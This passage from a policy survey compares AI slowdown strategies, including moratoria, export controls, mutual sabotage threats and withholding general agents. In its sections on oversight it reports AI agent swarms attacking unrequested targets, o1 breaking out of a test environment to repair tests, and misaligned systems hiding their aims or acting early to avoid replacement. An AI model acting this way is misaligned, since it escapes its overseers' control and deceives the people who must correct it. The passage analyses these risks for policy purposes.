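### Plan S, the shutdown

The scenario also includes Plan S, which is close to MIRI's draft. A new president seeks a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. Governments track most existing chips and ban research into better algorithms, while people keep using the models they already have. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99 percent of AI compute, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

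Hamamoto quotes the authors as saying they are "sympathetic to Plan S and think that it might be better than Plan ...". They rank it lower mainly because they expect any such deal to break down, plausibly within a decade or so. If Plan A collapsed after several years, researchers would at least have learned from more capable systems and used them for safety work, whereas if Plan S collapsed, the race would resume with less of that work done.

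Scher and colleagues distrust this use of AI. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either aligned systems or a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. The choice between the plans therefore depends on how long a treaty would last and how hard alignment is. Someone who expects the treaty to last and alignment to be very hard should prefer Plan S.

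A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement suggested using a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. One of the authors replied that a large rise across the whole population would be unlikely even in 60 years.

### Objections to the designs

Plan A needs regulators to judge repeatedly whether the next step is safe. Its authors concede that Plan S is simpler, and so harder for well-meaning but inexpert officials to get wrong. MIRI's draft has the same advantage, since inspectors can measure computation much more easily than safety. But the draft is still complicated, because it also includes research controls and requires finding thousands of small clusters.

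Many critics doubt that governments would attempt either design. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" first among common criticisms. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the American government follows the authors' advice, but that they tried to justify China's agreement. A reader of the announcement objected that the scenario leaves out a more likely political response, in which the American government takes over the AI companies.

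Alexander answers that large political changes happen in crises, so somebody should have a plan ready before one comes. That is a reason to write the plan, but it doesn't make the crisis or the right response any more likely. The project has since reduced its initial request, suggesting in August 2026 that the United States could regulate its own companies first and seek an international agreement afterwards. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress.

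The two designs differ on whether to publish research. A commenter on LessWrong feared that under Plan A somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make inspecting data centres useless. An author replied that Plan A includes attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge. Publication is worse if the algorithm exists, but secrecy makes cheating by a government or company harder to notice.

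Another danger is a sudden restart. Under Plan A the world keeps building data centres, so if the deal failed, developers might race with ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calls this "dry tinder", according to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The plan to destroy the new data centres is meant to prevent this, but it would require each government to give up its best hardware when it most wanted to use it. The same document suggests limiting compute rather than algorithms, which would leave less hardware to redirect. But algorithms would keep improving, and nobody can undo those improvements.

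Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after meeting conditions such as years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work. The United States and China would both have to agree, so either could prolong the halt, and a government that wanted to restart sooner would have to persuade the other or withdraw. Under Plan A, regulators decide when to trust AI systems that have done most of the alignment research themselves. Kokotajlo warns that a capable misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Guards and rival AIs can make it harder for such a system to escape, but regulators would still need evidence about its aims that it could not have faked.

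## Holding rivals back so that the leader can slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the leader can gain time without its rivals' consent, which a brokered pause requires. Democracies would deny authoritarian rivals the means to build advanced AI, especially chips, and use their longer lead to slow down. Amodei wanted the longer lead well before he wanted to slow down, and much of the criticism is about how the two goals fit together.

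### From the entente to a speed limit

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its AI to gain military superiority and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even its opponents would eventually find it better to join. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, again called for strong export controls and energetic development at home in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal.

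*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) proposed a second use for the lead, which was to build powerful AI more carefully. Amodei still thought it untenable to stop AI or slow it substantially, because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped. But he thought that if democracies withheld chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies for a few years, they would have enough of a buffer to slow down slightly and still win comfortably. Common rules would govern the race between their own companies.

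That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described the coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips and equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression.

By September Amodei wanted a definite slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about these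 risks from the weak models they had. But he believes even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei also said that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and if they came through safely, they could dominate democracies militarily. Anything that lengthens the lead therefore allows more slowing. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Amodei thinks his measures could widen the American lead significantly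 over the next three to five years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two essays make these requests:

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Give outside evaluators the access an employee has; agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally; disclose serious incidents; wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones |
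| US government | Require evaluators at every frontier company; help companies coordinate where the law is an obstacle | Make testing mandatory; take the power to block releases, training and internal use; set the wait at 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend it |
| Policy towards China | Sell it no AI chips or chipmaking equipment; act against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and copying of models; seek coordination, with attention to verification | Keep the export controls while pursuing coordination on safety; pass three bills |

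The bills are MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It is working with embedded evaluators, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

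### How each measure acts on a follower

A follower improves its AI through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion can bring it level with the leader but not past it. If the leader stops, guarding its secrets will therefore delay the follower in catching up, but only a limit on the follower's own research can delay its progress past the leader.

Chip controls limit the follower's own research. Developers need chips to train models, to test ideas, and increasingly to run the AI systems that do the research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. But many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so the extra compute might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast. On those numbers, research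 speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a control that cut a follower's chips to a quarter would roughly halve its research speed.

Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly, by keeping the follower from manufacturing substitutes. Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, testified to the Senate in December 2025 that chips and these tools were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chinese companies can get around the controls by using smuggled chips or renting computing time in a third country, which is why Amodei asks for action on both. A government can also lift the controls, as the United States partly did in late 2025, a decision that alesziegler, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, thought might do no harm. And a new control doesn't remove the chips a follower already has, so it would do little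 for a leader that wanted to slow down next month.

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, slows the spread of the leader's advances to rivals. A follower that steals the weights has the leader's model at once, without doing any of the research. Stolen methods help less, because the follower still has to train a model, but they save it months of experiments. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights and methods. He adds that the labs are not on course to withstand a state's spies and would probably need government help. Chip controls also limit what a thief gains, because with fewer chips it can run fewer copies of a stolen model.

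Distillation is another form of diffusion, in which the follower puts many questions to the leader's model and trains its own on the answers. The follower needs only ordinary customer accounts. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). China's commerce ministry calls the American accusations groundless. Companies can look for suspicious accounts and refuse certain customers. Anthropic, for example, has barred majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, wherever they operate. But a developer can stop distillation entirely only by restricting the model to its own staff.

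Sabotage is the most extreme option. A cyberattack could corrupt a training run or cut off a data centre's power, and a missile could destroy the building. This would stop the follower's own research at once, including work on chips it already owned. It would also be an attack on another country, which could retaliate with similar attacks.

### Whether the lead is long enough to spend

Parrack argues that the United States can afford to slow down because its main advantage is compute, and not its few months' lead in research. He estimates that it has nine times as much compute as China. American developers could use up some of their lead on safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips. Or they could spend twice as much compute on research as China does, so that the lead grew again, and put the rest into safety. If China spent half its compute on research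 and one American project matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. (If three American companies each matched it separately, the figure would be 15.)

He adds that going at full speed also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier developer might lose less time than it expects.

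Parrack considers the possibilities that export controls fail and that China pools its compute while American companies can't. The second would weaken his case considerably, because the ninefold advantage is for the US as a whole and the lab that has to stay ahead has a smaller advantage.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing while trying to slow China down. Lifland therefore accepts restrictions on China as a fallback, whereas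 Amodei wants them in place from the start, alongside any talks. How much time the restrictions would add to a unilateral slowdown depends on how long China would take to catch up, which nobody has measured directly.

### Threatening each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also relies on sabotage, but in its proposal rivals threaten each other with it. The proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

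If one state tries to build superintelligence first, it may come to dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals have reason to disable the project in either case. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so vulnerable to such attacks that something like deterrence already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects that the rivals don't attack by mistake. They also want strict controls on chips and model weights, largely to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

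A threat to attack anyone who bids for dominance restrains the leader most, since the leader is usually the closest to succeeding, whereas chip controls restrain only the follower. If the leader extended its lead and then developed AI as fast as it could, it would give its rivals more reason to attack. It would be safer if it went slowly and let them see that it was doing so. The threat deters even a leader that doesn't care about safety, as long as it wants to avoid losing its data centres.

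For this to work, rivals need a long enough response window, which is the time a country has to detect and answer a secret advance before it becomes decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same project and disagree about whether it was a bid for dominance. Faster AI research would shorten the window. Better security might too, because a lab that keeps spies out is harder to watch as well as harder to copy. A leader that wanted both a long lead and stable deterrence would need a way to show its rivals what it was doing without revealing its methods.

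### Provoking the race

Chinese reactions to the September essay were hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while asking for measures to set China back.

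Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that there is a worse danger, which is that an overwhelming American lead could convince China that it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI that matched the range of human abilities, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues add that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", in which case the United States could start the race it fears.

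Amodei's argument doesn't require China to be racing in that sense. Chinese developers are already only months behind, and they could overtake a leader that slowed down by continuing as they are. Restrictions haven't ruled out talks either. The US and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in the same month as the essay, while the chip controls were still in dispute. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post is good evidence of resentment but only weak evidence that restrictions make Chinese developers go faster, because Liu's stated reason for joining the "cruel arms race" is that other companies would build the same models if he slacked off, and they might do so with or without export controls.

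The effect on negotiations may matter more. A government that has spent years trying to widen its lead will find it harder to persuade its rival that it wants to give up some of that lead. Lifland's order, with the offer first, avoids some of this difficulty but risks giving the follower time if the talks fail.

### Spending the margin on speed

Export controls lengthen a lead whether or not anyone then slows down. If Congress passed the three chip bills without limiting the speed of AI development, American companies would have a larger lead but the same reasons to race each other. President Trump's administration has so far been more interested in winning than in slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as insisting that the United States is leading China and "will continue to do so".

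Anthropic's record gives critics some support. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. The company has since announced the waiting period and the six-week delay, but their effects would be small. Lifland's model suggests that a 14-day wait, applied to every new model from now on, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Because the company's other research continues in the meantime, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

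Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, first compared AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changes the slower speed to 85 km/h.

In Amodei's defence, one company can't use a whole country's lead by slowing down alone, so he wants a law that binds Anthropic's American rivals too. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That would use up a large part of an American lead of three to nine months, so on this point the proposed law is much closer to Amodei's argument than Anthropic's voluntary steps are. Legislators could also make the bargain explicit by putting the chip controls and the waiting period in the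 same bill.

### What a Chinese lead would mean

Amodei's limit on slowing down makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that AI with better test scores isn't enough to build drones, which also take factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. He also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but, when discussing China, expects it to obey the Chinese state.

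Others question the assumptions about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a state can be authoritarian at home without being a threat abroad. Shultz sees no evidence for Amodei's suggestion that Chinese developers care less about alignment. He also disputes that American companies are "carefully preventing" misalignment, given how many incidents OpenAI has admitted.

Amodei's fullest answer is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines AI equivalent to a country of 100 million geniuses, with groups of 10 million working on tasks such as military strategy and drone manufacture. A nation without such AI, or even three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. This explains how a lead in AI could become military power, including through some of the manufacturing that Bauschard thinks the argument neglects. But three years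 is a much longer gap than a slight miscalculation would produce. If American companies slowed down slightly too much, China might lead by a month or two, and the American companies could speed up again. A lead that short would be decisive only if AI were progressing so fast that a month or two made a large difference in capability. Amodei does expect progress to accelerate, but his case for a strict limit then depends on that forecast.

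His worry about alignment is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on Chinese intentions. A Chinese project that was no more careful than an American one would be just as likely to lose control of its AI, and an American slowdown would not make it any safer. That gives each country a reason to hold the other back, and it gives both a reason to prefer a slowdown they can check.

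## Releasing only narrow systems and withholding general agents

A leader that cannot slow its rivals can still choose what it builds. It could withhold general agents and keep selling narrow systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold or check software for flaws. It would need neither a treaty nor export controls. But such proposals often leave it unclear whether the leader would have general agents for its own use.

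### Who would have the agents

A developer can decline to build general agents, build them but let only its own staff use them, or build them and release only what they produce, such as a drug or a software fix.

| Policy | What outsiders receive | What the developer has inside | Dangers the policy reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build general agents | Narrow systems | Narrow systems | Misuse, copying and loss of control |
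| Use them only inside the company | Narrow systems | General agents | Misuse and copying |
| Release only their products | Drugs, designs, software fixes | General agents | Misuse and copying |

An agent with aims its developers did not intend can deceive them just as well if the company never releases it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that even an AI confined to a closed computer environment can affect the world through the people who operate it. An internet connection gives it far more reach. They also argue that while such a system was weaker than people, it would do best to pretend to share their aims. It might act early if it learned that a new version was about to replace it, and leading companies replace their models every few months.

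Internal use may even put the agents where they could do the most harm. The obvious use for them is AI research, which would give them access to the code and chips used to build their successors.

Releasing only an AI's products adds a check in some fields. Regulators require years of trials before doctors can prescribe a drug, whether a person or an AI designed it. Large software updates don't have to go through comparable trials, and Yudkowsky's objection to inspecting an AI's plans applies to them as well.

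Leaving general agents unbuilt and building them without releasing them both reduce dangers other than loss of control. Customers cannot use an agent for crime if they have no access to it, and followers cannot train their own models on its answers. But a leader that fears losing control of the agents has to leave them unbuilt. Without inspectors, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has built no general agents or is hiding them, so a rival has little reason to relax when the leader announces that it is withholding them.

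### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the fullest case for releasing only narrow systems and withholding general agents. He divides AGI into three properties that match its initials: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks the danger lies in combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

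Aguirre is least worried about systems that are only autonomous, only general or only highly capable. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable, but only at one game. Systems that combine two of these properties are more useful and riskier, and would take a major effort to manage. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to argue that a tool need not be safe, as long as it isn't inherently unsafe.

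Under this rule, developers could still legally build narrow systems that outperform any human, intelligent general systems that only answer questions, and general systems that stop short of superhuman ability. They could also build a general and capable system by connecting many components in a way that people can follow, with no single component close to AGI. If a system acts by itself, Aguirre wants its developer to state the probability of failure and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Ideally the justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down.

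Aguirre would enforce the line with strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties, and with caps on compute, for example 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running. He and MIRI both want to prevent superintelligence, but his training cap is a thousand times higher than the point at which MIRI's draft treaty bans new models. His running cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips at the speed MIRI assumes.

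A narrow system can still be dangerous. Aguirre says that an expert virology system should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive, because it could help somebody make a weapon. He is unsure whether people could manage powerful tools in general.

He also concedes that the three properties are hard to separate. Pushing one of them very far tends to raise the others, and it may be difficult to build a highly general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. Even a task that looks narrow can need broad knowledge. He gives the example of driving, where a car has to cope with almost anything that might appear on the road.

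### Why tools tend to become agents

People had been arguing about that concession for more than a decade. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the institute, which later became MIRI. It was trying to work out how to give a powerful agent the right goals, and Karnofsky objected that nobody needed to build an agent. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it.

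In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the second. Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, since nearly all software could already be used that way. He added that such a tool might help researchers solve the problem of safe agents so well that the Institute's earlier work would no longer matter.

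Critics told him that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the Institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was a fair answer to the Institute, but a leader that gives up agents on its own gains little, because somebody still has to stop the others.

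In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the pressure to build agents comes from much more than a race for power, partly because human review slows AI down. If an AI needs ten minutes for a task and a person needs another ten to check the result, making the AI a thousand times faster only about doubles the output, because the check still takes ten minutes. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. This has already happened in chess, where people working with programs once beat programs playing alone, but from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided their games.

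Gwern also argues that agents learn and reason better than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to study, decide how long to work on a problem, and run an experiment when it lacks information. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs fewer patients than one of fixed length. Since an agent can always refrain from acting, it should be able to match any tool and will sometimes do better. This assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is pointless. The argument also concerns only performance, so someone could accept it and still prefer the weaker, safer system.

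Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, was more hopeful. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected general AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task, including the development of new services. A translation system might know more history and chemistry than any person and still only translate. Agents would be one product among many, and he thought that very general ones would add little value.

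Drexler also partly answers the argument about speed. Fast reactions matter in tactical decisions, so people will hand many of those decisions to AI. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

Drexler correctly predicted that companies would sell AI as a service, but as of 2026 the service usually comes from one general model rather than a collection of specialists. Gwern's prediction about demand has held up better. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies are making their systems more like agents because users want them to.

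The same supplement argues that developers cannot simply choose to build docile tools, because systems become more driven as training makes them more effective. It cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to repair faulty tests. If training generally has this effect, a company trying to build a very capable tool could end up with an agent.

Users can also turn a narrow system into an agent themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks a question-answering AI what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. The program and the AI together act as an agent, even though the AI only answers questions. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool's own advice might be to make it an agent. If someone asks for the best plan using the resources they have, those resources will usually include the AI,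 and the best plan may be to put it in charge. A developer can watch for such programs when the model runs on its own servers, but not once it has published the model's weights.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on modern neural networks, thinks better training could keep a very capable system from becoming an agent. He and his colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and the means to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

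The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weights each by how plausible the data make it. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how probable Y is by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories describe how a new drug acts on the liver and, given the data, they have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the drug would cause damage with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second, the overall probability of damage is 0.63 + 0.06, or 69 percent. An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write about such a drug. The Scientist AI would treat those statements, which may be mistaken or dishonest, as evidence about what the drug does.

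Bengio and colleagues expect this to be safe because every question has exactly one correct probability, given the data. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. They would also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which nobody sees the system's answers, so that an election forecast, for example, could not come true merely because voters had read it. They think more compute makes agents more dangerous, whereas it would bring this system closer to the correct probabilities.

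They acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate that ideal, and the errors might leave room for something like a goal. They also accept that users could build an agent around the system by asking it one question after another. As a defence, another copy of the system would check each question and answer, and block any that was too likely to cause harm. This guard would have to be at least as capable as the system it was guarding.

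For a leader with only months to spare, the timetable is a bigger problem. The full design requires training a new kind of system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a long-term project. In the short term, they plan to adapt an existing frontier model into a guard that estimates how much harm an agent's proposed action could do. That might be feasible within a short lead, but the guard would have the weaknesses of a model trained in the usual way. The leader would also still be using general agents, though the guard would make them somewhat safer.

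### Withholding and narrowing in 2026

Two companies tested parts of this option in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to a general model, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to remove one dangerous skill from such a model.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class for general use, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

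The restriction ended when Anthropic had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These limited what customers could do with Mythos but did not make the model itself narrower. Rivals had probably not caught up by then. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it found it unclear how much the model helped discover them in practice. Competitors who kept to the trend would have matched it in about November. Commercial pressure may also have shortened the wait.

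The delay gave the chosen organisations a head start on repairs, but it could not reduce the risk of losing control of Mythos inside Anthropic, which had already built it. The episode also complicates the case for narrow tools, because the defenders were using a powerful general model, the kind of system that Aguirre would want developers to approach with great care or not build at all.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skills by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

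Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. Filtering removed 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of the test. But the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

A likely explanation is that hacking is mostly programming. A model that understands software can often figure out how to break it without having read about attacks. This supports Habryka's view that skills spread from one field to another, at least when the fields are as close as these. Filtering might do more in a subject such as virology, where some of the important knowledge comes from specialised laboratory work and is harder to deduce. One test of one model can't settle that, and Moonshot's filter may have missed some of the material.

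The filtering also did not change the model's autonomy, and its effect may not last. Moonshot published the weights, so anyone with enough chips and the removed material can try to train the skill back in. Aguirre had warned that people can usually remove a model's safeguards once they are free to modify it.

Drexler's proposal goes much further than Moonshot's filter. Developers would optimise a general learning system to be as compact as possible, which would remove its knowledge of geography, chemistry, history and everything else it did not need to learn. They would then train copies for particular jobs. Kimi is not a test of this approach, and nobody has shown that it works with a system as capable as today's models.

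It is easier to build a narrow system from the beginning. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. He also suggests a compromise in which a developer uses half its compute for general training and half for one field, to get superhuman skill in that field backed by near-human general ability. Given the Kimi case, one would want to test such a system in neighbouring fields as well before calling it a tool.

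### What tools could do during a halt, and what people would give up

Narrow systems could do some of the work that a halt requires. Aguirre wants the American government to replace the race to AGI with an Apollo-style programme devoted to AI that people can control. The programme would develop security mechanisms for chips, so that governments could see and limit what large clusters do. It would also find ways to prove that a system has a working off switch, and use AI to rewrite existing software so that engineers can verify its security. Work on the chip mechanisms would be especially useful to a leader that hoped to broker a pause, since MIRI expects the most secure versions to take years to develop.

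The programme would also pay for AI in science. In medicine, Aguirre would give powerful tools to human biologists and chemists instead of filling a data centre with artificial ones. MIRI's draft treaty would also allow medical systems through exemptions. Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without AGI. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who said that GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth even if nobody trained anything larger.

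Withholding general agents would delay some benefits. Aguirre admits that cures for many diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He considers the delay worthwhile because people can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, but they may not be able to undo a disaster. Most people would then get the benefits later, though those who died in the meantime would not.

Carlsmith is sympathetic to this idea. He writes that restraint can mean steering AI as well as stopping it, and that developers may have many harmless designs available, including narrow systems, less agentic ones and systems with short-sighted goals. But he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than supporters of plans like Aguirre's tend to hope, and warns advocates of restraint against playing them down.

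Withholding general agents could slow alignment research, much of which Carlsmith expects AI systems to do. A leader without such agents would have to rely on people with tools. Karnofsky and Bengio both think a system that only answers questions could greatly help with this research, but people would still have to run the experiments and connect the results, so they would again be the bottleneck Gwern describes. The leader would be safer, but it would make slower progress on the research it was using its lead to do.

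Narrow tools could also make a slowdown less harmful by reducing deaths from disease, or the danger of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, during the wait. Carlsmith notes that the opposite could happen too, because AI that spreads knowledge of biology may raise the risk of a pandemic faster than defences improve. The effect therefore depends partly on who gets the tools.

### Holding off a rival's agents

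If the leader gives up general agents, a less careful developer will sooner or later have better ones. Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live even with superintelligent agents that did not share its values. Superintelligence gives an agent overwhelming power only if nobody else has comparable abilities, and other people could have those abilities through AI services.

Drexler's preparations begin with simulated contests in which some AI systems design attacks and others design defences. The planners would tilt the simulated physics in the attackers' favour and give the defenders far more resources, so that any defence that survived would have a wide margin. Governments would then install the defences before anyone needed them, watch for equipment that could support an attack, and intervene when they found it. Some components already exist, and Drexler mentions seL4, an operating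 system with mathematically proven security guarantees.

Gwern's point about speed is less damaging here than it first appears, because Aguirre's rule permits narrow systems that are both autonomous and highly capable. A defender that waits for a person to approve every response will lose to an agent attacking at machine speed, but the rule would allow an autonomous program that did nothing except detect intruders and shut them out of a network. But a general agent could change its approach. If it could not break into a network, it might bribe an employee or imitate a manager's voice, and the defenders would need a separate tool, or an alert person, for every route.

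Drexler's plan also needs a long period without serious opposition. He thought that services of superhuman quality could come before superintelligent agents, giving defenders time to prepare. But developers built capable general agents before governments had built anything like his defences. The American lead of three to nine months leaves little time to replace the world's software, and a single company's lead is even shorter.

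Software fixes can help attackers at first. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from Firefox patches. A leader that released only software fixes would show its rivals where the flaws were, and everyone who had not installed the fixes would be exposed. Watching for dangerous equipment would require something like Critch's "immune system", and Yudkowsky's objection about countries that refuse would apply here too.

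Aguirre does not rely on tools to win such a contest. He argues that neither country would gain from reaching AGI first, because the AI would end up with the power. But his example of how to enforce the limits starts with an American pause on the largest training runs. During the pause, the United States would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

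## Showing others the danger and stepping back

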